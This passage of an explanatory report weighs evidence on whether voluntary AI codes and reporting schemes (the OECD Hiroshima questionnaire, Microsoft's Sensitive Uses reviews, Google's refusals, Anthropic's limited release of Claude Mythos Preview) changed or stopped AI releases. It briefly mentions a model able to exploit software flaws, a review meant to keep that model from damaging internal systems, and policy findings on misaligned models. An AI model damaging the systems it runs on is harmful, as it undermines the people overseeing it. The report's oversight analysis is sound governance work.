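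Singapore is now extending both kinds of programme. AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that the government announced an accreditation scheme for AI testers on 18 May 2026. Accreditation could make test results more trustworthy, but companies would still decide how to act on them. The same announcement describes an update to Singapore's governance framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The update adds case studies from companies including PwC, Workday and Tencent. The announcement does not mention any launches these companies delayed or features they removed. For agents, the most useful evidence of such a change would be a permission that a company had planned to grant and then withheld, such as sending payments without approval.

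## Checking the OECD pilot and the company reports that followed

In the OECD's 2024 pilot, 20 organisations tried out a questionnaire, whereas Singapore's volunteers had their AI applications tested. The G7 had asked for a way to monitor how organisations follow its Hiroshima code of conduct, and the OECD drafted the questions. According to the G7, the pilot was meant to refine the draft and assess its effectiveness.

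A questionnaire is effective in this sense if people can understand and answer it, whether or not the code has changed any of their products. Some participants, such as academic bodies and auditing firms, may not have had a product to change. The answers are confidential, so the public evidence is the OECD's summary of participants' feedback.

### What participants criticised and what the OECD revised

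Most of the criticism was about filling in the form. Besides the 14 organisations that wanted fewer repetitive questions, the OECD counted 13 that asked for more flexible formatting, such as bullet points and links, and 12 that wanted clearer instructions, including word limits and examples. Six asked for closer alignment with other voluntary schemes, and six wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers.

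Nine organisations found key terms ambiguous, including "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". This criticism is the most relevant to deployment, because a company can't refuse a release for posing an unreasonable risk until someone decides which risks are unreasonable.

After the pilot, the G7 planned to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, shorten it, build an online form and create a brand for participants. The form and the brand both exist. The final questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The first is how each organisation defines risks "such as unreasonable risks", so companies define the disputed term themselves.

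Some repetition also remained. Organisations answer separate questions about how they identify, address and share information about the same four things: vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse. For the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first 24 public reports in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). About a third relied on references to their own earlier answers.

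### What the 39 questions ask

None of the 39 questions asks organisations to report a release they delayed, limited or refused. The two closest ask how the organisation tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development, and how testing informs "actions to address identified risks". A company could answer either question by describing a launch it postponed, but it could also answer fully by describing its usual procedure.

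Another question is whether the organisation documents the steps it takes after reported incidents. A company that answers yes has records that could show what it changed, but it is asked only whether and how it keeps them. Fourteen of the 39 questions begin with "Does your organization", and Bogen and colleagues found that questions of this type drew little detail about what companies do.

The Hiroshima form doesn't ask companies to list the releases they refused, which limits what a reader can conclude from the reports. If it did, an answer of "none" would be some evidence that a company's reviews rarely stop anything, whereas silence from a company that wasn't asked is much weaker evidence. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency did ask in a survey whether its assessment had changed anything, and the answers to that one question gave more evidence about effects than the whole Hiroshima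 form was designed to collect.

The OECD does little to check the answers. Under its rules for the first version, staff confirm that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not verify the substance of the answers. Organisations attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for acting inconsistently with its report, so a false statement could lead to removal if somebody discovers it.

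### What the first public reports contained

Public reporting began in February 2025. The OECD had published 19 reports by the end of April and 25 by the end of the year. Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed 20 of them for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?*

The analysis found that organisations evaluate risk by combining measurements with expert judgment, and that many use red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers of highly capable models have set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Organisations are also adding specialised committees, dedicated teams and board oversight to their existing governance structures.

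The OECD's summary of the analysis, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, lists ten main findings. Eight concern practices and activities, such as security measures, research spending and collaboration. One concerns the benefits of preparing a report, and one concerns improvements to the questionnaire. None of the ten describes a decision about a particular release.

Two of the practices in the summary could restrict a product: capability thresholds, which might hold back a model until its developer adds safeguards, and graduated deployment, which means releasing a system in stages. But companies also release products in stages to find bugs and avoid overloading their servers. To count a staged release as an effect of the code, a reader would need to know that the company dropped plans for a full release because of a risk the code covers.

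When the OECD (2025) announced the analysis, it wrote that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That may be true, but the evidence is the developers' own descriptions, which OECD staff had not verified.

Bogen and colleagues found most answers high-level and hard to verify, even the relatively detailed ones. Companies described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most did not clearly separate measures they had introduced from those they were planning or trying out, so a reader can't always tell whether a reported safeguard exists.

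The scope of more than half the reports also made them unlikely to reveal a design change. Thirteen of the 24 organisations wrote about company-wide practices, ten combined company policies with documentation of specific models, and only one focused mainly on specific models.

Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one co-author had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared. These ties would be a reason to doubt unusually warm praise, but they make the study's criticism of vague answers more credible, because some of those donors submitted reports.

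### Conditional promises and reported events

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) appears to include a stopping rule. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until its methods improve. The company checks whether its most capable models could help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks, or do expert-level work autonomously. Models rated low or medium risk can be deployed with appropriate safeguards. Those rated high or critical need further review and mitigations before deployment.

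This is a conditional promise about what Microsoft will do if something happens. A reported event has already happened, such as a pause that began on a certain date. The table separates these from two other kinds of statement in the same report. Its grades describe what Microsoft reported, before any check of the cause.

| Kind of statement | Example from Microsoft | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | A red team independent of product teams tests the highest-risk systems before deployment | Process change at most |
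| Conditional promise | Microsoft will pause if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | Process change at most |
| Plan | Future tests will use more advanced attacks | Nothing |
| Reported event | In 2024, automated tests began to cover false or risky election content | Process change |
| Reported event | All images from Bing Image Creator carry a record of their origin | Design change |

The promise gets the same grade as a new policy because it establishes only that the company has a new policy. A company can keep a promise to pause in an emergency without ever pausing, if no emergency occurs. If each of ten models had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of posing a risk that Microsoft could not mitigate, Microsoft would still have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never having to pause.

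But Microsoft could have made the same promise even if it had faced such a risk and found reasons not to pause. Microsoft decides whether a mitigation is sufficient, so a team under pressure to launch could settle for a weak one. A reader would learn more from the number of models that received each risk rating, and what happened to those rated high or critical. Microsoft could publish this information without explaining how to misuse a model.

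A public promise still has some value because employees, customers and journalists can quote it if Microsoft launches a model that seems to break it, which makes the promise harder to break. However, Microsoft attributes the promise to its own Frontier Governance Framework, so even a real pause would not necessarily be due to the Hiroshima code.

The image labels are a more concrete effect. They follow a technical standard for recording where content originated, and the Hiroshima code also encourages companies to authenticate content. But Microsoft helped found the coalition that develops the standard, which suggests that the company had its own reasons to adopt it. The code would deserve credit for the labels if Microsoft's records showed that, before the code appeared, the company had intended to leave Bing Image Creator's images unlabelled.

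Microsoft set up its red team in 2018, before the code existed, so the code can't have prompted it. In its answer about whether systems are fit to leave development, Microsoft explains who attacks which products and how it automates the tests. It adds that product teams' own red teaming is part of a launch readiness review. Microsoft does not name any product there that failed the review or passed only after a change.

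### What companies gained from preparing a report

Participants' strongest argument for the exercise is that it improved coordination inside their organisations. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed representatives of 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and seven Japanese companies. Many said they benefited from having to collect answers across departments. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an OECD article on the same interviews, many companies found clarifying roles and agreeing on terms as valuable as publishing the report.

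These benefits count as process changes, and it is easier to believe that the reporting exercise caused them than it is to credit most of the other pilots with the changes reported there. Lawyers, engineers and executives would have had little reason to assemble answers to these 39 questions if nobody had asked for them. The coordination could also affect later decisions. For example, an engineer who learns from the exercise which executive can delay a launch may raise a safety concern with that executive in time to do so.

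Some interviewees had mainly reorganised public information, while others had to gather new data and write new documents. The second group probably learned more about their own companies. Most interviewees had written their company's report, so they had a personal reason to consider the work worthwhile. Anonymity and the freedom to speak as individuals should have reduced the pressure to praise it, and interviewees did complain about unclear questions. None of the benefits that Ema and colleagues describe is a change to a particular AI system.

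Ema and colleagues also showed participants a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. Some objected strongly, fearing that rankings would penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The fear is reasonable, because a company that admitted to withdrawing a dangerous product could rank below one that admitted nothing. But the objection is to scoring the answers, and the OECD could ask about withdrawn products without ranking anyone.

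### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after another pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new form has 31 numbered questions, many with follow-ups, and combines tick boxes with written answers. It distinguishes between organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that use AI, and it also covers AI agents. The OECD made these changes in response to complaints that the first version was hard to interpret and its answers hard to compare.

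The most important addition is question 2.A in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*. It asks organisations to describe how they decide whether to deploy a model or system, including:

- who has the authority to decide
- what evidence and criteria they require
- which approvals the project needs
- which safeguards must be in place first

Good answers to this question would show whether a product team can approve its own launch or needs someone else's agreement. A related question is how the organisation decides that a severe risk is unreasonable. An organisation with no formal threshold can describe its decision criteria instead. Another question is who has final accountability for decisions about AI risk.

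Version 2.0 still has no question about the outcomes of launch reviews. A company could name the executive who approves launches, list every test the executive reviews and leave out that the executive has never refused a launch. The form has an optional question about the staff time and money that compliance takes each year, but none about how many releases compliance changed. Bogen and colleagues had recommended encouraging companies to explain how their governance had changed over time and to separate existing measures from planned ones, but the deployment question includes neither request.

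By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new form. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* covers the 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026. The first results on agents, in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, show both the strength and the limits of the form. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of these reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Sixteen described how they include agents in their wider risk management, and eight described assessing the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach as well as the model itself.

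The tick boxes make gaps easier to see. For example, six organisations with agents did not report a specific way to identify the risks, though they may still assess agents through their general procedures. The figure of 20 counts organisations that look for risks, but a company can find a serious risk and launch anyway.

The OECD plans a fuller analysis of reports submitted by 15 January 2027. Even without changing the form, it could count how many organisations give someone outside the product team the power to refuse a launch, and how many volunteered an example of that person doing so.

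## Checking corporate responsible AI reports for refusals and altered releases

A company that writes its own responsible AI report can describe a product it refused to launch, even if no questionnaire asks about one. Microsoft's record is the easiest to follow because it has run the same review programme for high-risk projects since 2017 or 2018 (its publications give both years) and has reported on it every year since 2023.

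### How Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review works

Microsoft adopted six AI principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* states each in one sentence, such as "AI systems should treat all people fairly." An internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, gives engineers more detailed instructions. Microsoft recognised that no rulebook could cover every use, so its Sensitive Uses programme reviews the riskier projects one at a time.

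According to Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper from May 2023, the review works like this:

1. Employees must report a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.
2. The Sensitive Uses team, which belongs to the company's Office of Responsible AI, examines the project with the people building it. The team uses their impact assessment and often consults specialists.
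3. For projects that are new in kind or have an especially high impact, a panel of Microsoft experts in fields such as engineering, law and human rights gives advice.
4. The team issues requirements that the project must meet in order to move forward.

The requirements can include technical safeguards, staff training or a narrower project. Reviewers have also advised some teams not to go ahead, according to Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training module for other organisations. The review therefore has a wider range of possible outcomes than that of Telstra's council, whose published options don't include refusal.

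According to the module, which seems to describe an earlier version of the process, Microsoft's senior leadership team makes the final decision on new, high-impact cases. Those executives are also responsible for sales. A record of when they overruled the reviewers, whether to approve a case or reject it, would show how much power the reviewers have.

The review also can't stop projects that nobody reports. Reporting is compulsory, but a salesperson who expects a refusal has a reason to decide that the project doesn't qualify for review.

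### The police deal that Microsoft turned down

In April 2019 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that the company had recently rejected a request from a Californian law enforcement agency. According to Claims Journal (2019), the agency wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to check the face of anyone it pulled over against a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that officers would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning more often than other people, because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men.

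The training module appears to describe the same case, though it doesn't name the state. In that account, the agency asked for three uses: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around the building. Microsoft's expert group judged the first use premature because the technology couldn't yet prevent harm when it made mistakes. The company agreed to support a trial of the two prison uses, on conditions that included human control, training for prison staff and further talks before any wider use.

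Microsoft's two accounts differ on who ended the traffic-stop project. In the policy paper, Microsoft "turned down the deal", but in the module, it explained the problems to the customer, who "decided not to pursue that scenario". These could both be true if the customer accepted a refusal. But if Microsoft only gave advice, the case doesn't show what it would have done had the customer insisted.

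The evidence that principles constrained this decision is good but incomplete. A real plan existed before the review, because an employee had submitted the agency's request. Microsoft's stated reason, unequal error rates for women and minorities, matches its fairness principle. The law doesn't explain the refusal, since Microsoft argued that laws on facial recognition still had to be written. The refusal also lasted, as Microsoft later extended it to all US police departments, and in 2025 government agencies still had to meet strict criteria to use its facial recognition services.

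Fear of bad publicity is harder to rule out as a cause. A wrongful arrest traced to Microsoft's software could have cost the company more than the contract was worth, though Microsoft has not published the contract's value. Microsoft also kept the prison work, so it may not have lost the whole deal. The grade for the traffic-stop use is "stop". The reviewers' minutes would probably show what caused the refusal.

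In the same talk, Smith said Microsoft had also rejected a deal with a country considered not free, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft has turned down California agency and foreign government contracts for facial biometrics*. This is also a stop, but outsiders can check even less of it without the country's name or the size of the deal.

### The facial recognition bans of June 2020

Three companies restricted facial recognition within a few days in June 2020. IBM stopped selling it for the foreseeable future. Amazon barred the police from using its software for a year. A day after Amazon, Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to US police until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights", according to Vanian's *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition technology* (2020).

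All three decisions count as restrictions, but the timing makes it doubtful that the companies' principles caused them. Microsoft had adopted its principles two years earlier. If fairness alone had required a general ban, the company could have announced one when it rejected the Californian request. By June 2020, however, protests over the police killing of George Floyd had spread across the United States. Public anger, and each company's wish not to be the last selling to the police, would explain why all three acted in the same week.

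Microsoft's earlier refusal makes its stated concern more believable. Its principles may have made the decision more likely, while the protests determined its timing. To separate the two effects, a reader would need to know whether Microsoft had discussed a general ban before the protests and how many police customers it gave up.

### Three years of case numbers

Microsoft has published a *Responsible AI Transparency Report* every year since 2024. The table combines figures on release decisions and the Sensitive Uses programme from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports.

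| Report | Period covered | Sensitive Uses cases | Reviews of generative AI releases | Refused | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2023 | 300 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| 2025 | 2024 | Not given | More than 1,300 | Not given | Not given |
| 2026 | July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 | Nearly 2,500 | Not given | Not given |

Microsoft therefore publishes the number of cases it reviewed in most years, which most of the pilots did not do, but it has left out how many ended in a refusal or an altered release. The growth in cases shows that reviewers are busier, but not whether they are strict. Adding the sensitive-use reviews to the generative AI reviews could also count some products twice, because a generative AI product can be a sensitive use.

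Microsoft's cumulative totals allow an estimate of the missing figure for 2024. The company had received more than 900 Sensitive Uses submissions by its 2024 report and had processed more than 1,900 by June 2026, a difference of about 1,000. Subtracting the 450 from the latest year leaves around 550 for the 18 months from January 2024 to June 2025, or roughly 370 a year. This is approximate because Microsoft rounds its totals and the first may include some cases from early 2024.

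Nothing similar can be done for refusals. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it had "declined opportunities" after Sensitive Uses reviews, so there has probably been more than one. But its example was the Californian police deal, which Smith had made public by April 2019. The same paper counts more than 600 reviews since July 2019, so that refusal isn't among them, and the number of later projects Microsoft refused is unknown.

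Publishing the outcomes would take little extra work, because Microsoft already sorts its cases in other ways. In its 2026 report, more than 30% of Sensitive Uses cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. Those customer systems amount to about 135 projects in a year, the same kind of work as the police deal. Microsoft could publish how many of them it refused, narrowed or approved unchanged without identifying any customer.

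Under new rules for AI applications that Microsoft gets from other companies, deployments in restricted categories "cannot proceed". Microsoft's Hiroshima report, which the OECD publishes, defines restricted uses more loosely, as those "subject to specific restrictions". Outsiders can check a flat ban only if they can see the list of banned uses and learn when a team's project fell under it.

The law explains at least part of that list. In its 2025 report, Microsoft said it had created new restricted uses to match practices the EU's AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring. It also searched its existing products for prohibited practices, but it did not report whether any product had to change. If one did, the change would be due to the Act, because Microsoft would have had to make it even without any principles.

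### What Microsoft changed in its products

Microsoft has documented altered products better than refused ones. In 2022 it announced that it would retire tools that guess a person's emotional state, gender or age from their face. IAPP's *Microsoft unveils framework for responsible AI* attributes this to a new version of the company's Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft also limited facial recognition to approved customers and uses, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft restricts facial recognition services, sunsets facial analysis*.

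The removal is a design change, and it passes the check for an earlier plan because the tools were already available. The cause is less certain. Sarah Bird, a Microsoft product manager, cited privacy, but she also wrote that experts don't agree on what emotions are and that facial expressions don't reveal them reliably across groups of people. A company could retire such a tool because it doesn't work. Tech Monitor reports that Google had blocked some emotions in its own cloud tool because the results were inaccurate, and that stricter regulation was approaching.

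The removal may also have been narrower than it sounded. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that Microsoft's promise applied to "open-ended API access", a general service that any developer could build on. The promise left open whether Microsoft would use the same methods in other ways.

The 2024 report gives before-and-after figures for one change. NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that rates news sources, tried to make the image generator Microsoft Designer illustrate well-known false stories about politics. About 12% of the 275 images contained problematic content. After Microsoft improved its filters and tried the prompts again, the share fell to 3.6%. It isn't clear whether the second figure covers all the prompts or only those that had failed, and fixing known failures is easier than preventing new ones. Still, Microsoft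 published a bad score and named the tester, which companies in Singapore's testing pilots rarely did.

In the 2025 report, the clearest link between a review and a product is the case of Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The product team adopted several safeguards to meet the Sensitive Uses team's requirements. The feature is off until a radiologist asks for it, and no draft can enter a patient's record without the radiologist's approval. By the end of a public trial, radiologists had accepted almost three quarters of the drafts with minor edits or none. The rest presumably needed larger changes or went unused, so the human check did affect what reached patients.

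We don't know what Microsoft would have built without the review. Radiologists are responsible for their reports, so hospitals might have insisted that radiologists approve them even if the reviewers hadn't. This case therefore rates "design change" at most.

The same report also includes a change that customers asked for. In November 2024, Microsoft gave administrators a separate control to switch off web search in Microsoft 365 Copilot without switching off other features. This was useful for privacy, but repeated requests from paying customers are a sufficient commercial reason to add a setting, so the principles were only a label for the change.

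### A case study from 2026: children in generated images

Microsoft launched MAI-Image-1, a model that creates pictures from written descriptions, in autumn 2025. Before the launch, the team tested the model without external safeguards and found that some prompts could produce harmful pictures. The team then turned on filters for prompts and pictures, ran its own set of attacks, added more detectors and tested the result on a public benchmark.

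A final review, on child safety, found that the model could include children when a prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team adjusted the sensitivity of its safeguards to make such pictures rarer and reduce the chance of children appearing in worrying situations. The model then blocked more pictures, including some harmless ones, which the team accepted.

This is a design change, and the four causal checks give a mixed result:

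- **Earlier plan:** The safeguards had a less sensitive setting before the review, but Microsoft doesn't publish either setting or the number of harmless pictures blocked.
- **Principle in the reason:** The stated reason is child safety. It fits the principle of reliability and safety, though the case study doesn't tie the adjustment to that principle.
- **Other sufficient reasons:** Laws against child sexual abuse images explain why Microsoft needs filters. They don't explain why it would block an innocent picture of a trampoline. Fear of a scandal might.
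- **Persistence:** MAI-Image-2, released in spring 2026, used the same basic safeguards, and Microsoft added stricter filtering of images involving children when it offered the model to developers.

The verdict is therefore "unknown". The company would need to add only the old and new settings, the share of harmless pictures blocked at each, and a note of who chose between them. If the product team had argued for the old setting and lost, that would be strong evidence that the principles constrained the decision.

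Microsoft writes that assessment teams reviewed the results at every release checkpoint, but the case study doesn't mention a checkpoint that the model failed. The report's example of a web agent that answers customers' questions includes a rule that teams "halt deployment if quality bars are not met." Like the pause in Microsoft's Hiroshima report, this is a conditional promise, and Microsoft doesn't report that a team has had to halt a deployment because of it.

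### What Google turned down

Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, in October 2018, four months after publishing its AI principles. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit those principles, and that it lacked government certifications required for parts of the contract.

The second reason weakens this refusal as evidence, despite its visible cost. If the missing certifications would have kept Google from winning, it gave up very little by leaving. The principles would have made the difference only if Google could have obtained the certifications in time or shared the work with another company. Google's employees had also protested against its military work that year, which gave it another reason to stay away.

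A smaller refusal, graded "stop", is more convincing in some ways. Reuters reported in September 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted to use AI to help decide whom to lend money to. After weeks of discussion, Google concluded that the system could repeat racial and gender biases. The customer was willing to pay, the refusal concerned a specific use, and the reason matches Google's principle against unfair bias.

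The law is the main rival explanation. Lenders in the United States may not discriminate by race or sex, so Google's lawyers could have objected even if the company had no AI principles. Still, banks may legally use statistical models to assess borrowers, and Google could have tried to build one that complied. Records of the discussion would show whether the lawyers considered the legal risk acceptable.

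### When a company changes its principles

Google's original principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote at the time about global competition for leadership in AI and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on national security. The revised principles still refer to human rights and international law, but they no longer rule out whole categories of work.

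A principle can determine a decision in 2018 even if the company drops it in 2025, just as a repealed law may once have changed people's behaviour. The revision therefore doesn't undermine the evidence from Google's earlier refusals, but it does limit what Google can claim about future decisions. If a company can remove a principle when it becomes expensive, the principle constrains individual teams more than it constrains the executives who can rewrite it.

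The removal is also some evidence that the old list constrained Google's decisions, since a company has little reason to attract criticism by deleting a rule that never restricts it. Alternatively, Google may already have been interpreting the list so loosely that it no longer mattered, and deleted it to make the text match its practice. If the list had been constraining Google, the company should have begun to accept military or surveillance projects after February 2025 that its reviewers would previously have refused. Otherwise, the mix of projects should have stayed much the same.

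Google's celebrity recognition tool is a small test of this kind. Singapore published the limits on the tool as a case study, and they matched Google's old rule against surveillance. If Google kept those limits after removing the rule, something else must also support them, such as fear of bad publicity or a continuing commitment to human rights. If it relaxed them soon afterwards, the rule probably mattered. Neither result would be conclusive, because demand from governments and Google's view of its competitors changed over the same period.

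Readers can avoid this problem by checking which version of a principle was in force on the date of a decision. Companies could make that easier by publishing every old version with the reasons for each change. Microsoft did part of this in 2026, when it said that an update to its Frontier Governance Framework clarified how it tracks risks such as loss of control but did not change its operational policy.

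### Why Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not make generally available. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could also work out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long technical report on the model, gives these abilities as the main reason for the decision. The model could help attackers break into software as well as help defenders repair it.

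Anthropic instead gave access to a limited group for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the group included Apple, Google, Microsoft and eight other launch partners, plus more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

The grade is "restriction". Anthropic would probably have put the model on general sale otherwise, because this was the first model it had published a system card for without also doing so. It gave up the income its most capable model would have earned from ordinary customers, although the credits cost it less than their face value because it sets the price.

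According to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements." That policy, which Anthropic has published, sets out how the company assesses and handles catastrophic risks from its models. The conclusions Anthropic reports under it cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks overall remained low.

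Anthropic doesn't say that the model crossed a threshold set in advance for this danger. The company made a judgement after seeing what the model could do. It doesn't cite a legal duty or report that US officials demanded a restriction, though it was discussing the model's abilities with them and they may have influenced the decision.

Commercial interest explains some of the decision. Anthropic gained close contact with large companies that could become customers, and after the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Later in 2026 it began selling a related product that uses its public models to scan code for flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. A major cyberattack carried out with Mythos Preview would also have badly hurt its business. However, Anthropic could have sold a security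 product and released the model widely at the same time, so the specific danger, rather than these benefits, explains why it held the model back.

This case is awkward for both sides of the argument about AI principles. Anthropic made a large, visible sacrifice because of a risk, which critics of voluntary commitments doubt developers will do. But its published policy didn't require the restriction, and the company would presumably have made the same decision without the policy, so the case is no evidence that the policy constrains releases. Because no published rule required the restriction, none determined when Anthropic could lift it.

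Anthropic planned from the start to release models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. On 6 October 2026 it expanded a programme that gives qualified security professionals three tiers of access to its strongest models, including the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The members of Project Glasswing moved to one of these tiers. Anthropic appears to have loosened its restriction on access in stages, as it had promised, but outsiders can't check whether the safeguards had reached a level the company set beforehand.

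For the first time, Anthropic also required an early version of the model to pass a 24-hour review before its staff could use it widely. The review was meant to reduce the chance that the model would damage internal systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. The reviewers could therefore have delayed the model further, but we can't tell from this one result how serious a problem they would have had to find.

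### When a developer can't limit access

Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview because partners reached the model through Anthropic's own service and a few cloud platforms. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. These developers can't refuse a customer or block a dangerous request on someone else's computer, so they have to make the model safer before release, for example by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. A skilled user could still undo this by training the model further on the missing material.

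Suppose a lab removes this material, and the model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%. The grade is "design change", and the model fails twice as much of the test as it would have. But if the lab's previous model scored 30%, the new one still gains 50 percentage points instead of 60. The lab has given up a sixth of the improvement and released a model that is far better at hacking than the previous one.

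Comparing the model's scores with and without the material would show how much removing it changed the model, but not why the lab removed it. Preventing misuse would fit almost any list of AI principles, so to credit a particular principle, a reader would need a record, made before training, of someone citing that principle as the reason to remove the material.

A maximum score used as a risk threshold could explain the release only if the lab had set it between 80% and 90%. With a lower limit, the model would have failed even after the change. If a law required the lab to remove the material, the law would explain the removal.

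Judging by the drop in the score alone would probably overstate the commercial cost. Most customers don't buy a general model to carry out cyberattacks, and some businesses may prefer one that is worse at them. The model would be less useful to security researchers, who use the same skills to find flaws before criminals do.

The most informative record would be the lab's own comparison of different amounts of filtering. If the lab rejected a stricter version that scored much lower on hacking, its reason would show how much ability it was willing to give up for safety.

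## What independent studies found about voluntary codes and conduct

Most public evidence on AI pilots and company reviews comes from the organisations that ran them, and it usually lacks a comparison group. Outside researchers have used experiments, interviews and scoring schemes to study voluntary codes. The best comparison between companies that adopted a code and companies that didn't comes from the chemical industry.

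### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics to guide decisions about software. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer.

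Seventy-eight randomly chosen participants were told that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture. They saw a short version and could open the full text. The other 90 were told only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas, most based on questions that developers had posted online, by choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. One dilemma, which resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, asked about writing software to cheat a test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 (43%) were willing to write the software, compared with 21 of the 56 (38%) who did not see the code.

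These groups are too small to rule out a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval for the code's effect runs from a drop in willingness of about 13 percentage points to a rise of 24. A drop from 38% to 25% would be valuable, and this experiment could easily have missed it. Some dilemmas also left little room for improvement. In both groups, about 84% of professionals would already stay late at work instead of copying data to a personal drive.

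The experiment measured what people said they would do, and it compared a written code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no ethical guidance. The dilemmas also made the ethical problem clear to every participant, so the experiment couldn't test Commonwealth Bank's argument that principles remind busy developers of problems they would otherwise overlook.

Knowing about a real scandal was more clearly associated with people's choices. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case would write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. But the researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, or may have recognised which answer looked bad.

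Experiments in other fields have had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

### What gives ethics staff power

Developers in an experiment don't face the launch dates and managers they would at work. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They looked for "decoupling", a sociological term for when daily work either ignores official policy or follows it without producing the intended result. In the second case, a company would report a change in process but no change in design.

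Reviewers had much more influence when product teams consulted them early. Interviewees said their suggestions could shape a product that was still an idea, but teams often consulted them only after training the model, when a major change would delay the launch. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee's approval for sensitive uses. They mostly liked this system, which resembles Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review.

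Reviewers also needed senior managers to give them money, staff time and the authority to require changes. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch. Others described further obstacles:

- **Performance targets:** An intern's team had to show that leaving a platform unchanged would cost more money than making it safer. He never saw evidence strong enough to do that.
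- **Missing thresholds:** Engineers who tried fairness tools asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often nobody could tell them.
- **Reorganisations:** The same intern had three bosses in three months, which made it hard to learn what earlier teams had tried.
- **Personal risk:** One man left his company partly because he expected to be the person who had to tell teams to cancel a launch, without any protection.

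Ethics staff had no formal authority, so they relied on persuasion. One interviewee rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This makes it harder to tell whether a principle caused a decision by checking the stated reason. If a team changes its model after a reviewer raises a concern about fairness, quality may be the reason recorded in the minutes. The reviewer's original request would then be better evidence than the team's explanation, but it would not show whether the team would have made the same change for quality alone.

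The interviews show how reviewers gain and lose influence, but not how often they change a product. Ali and colleagues, one of whom worked at Google, contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, and staff who had stopped a secret project may have been unable to discuss it.

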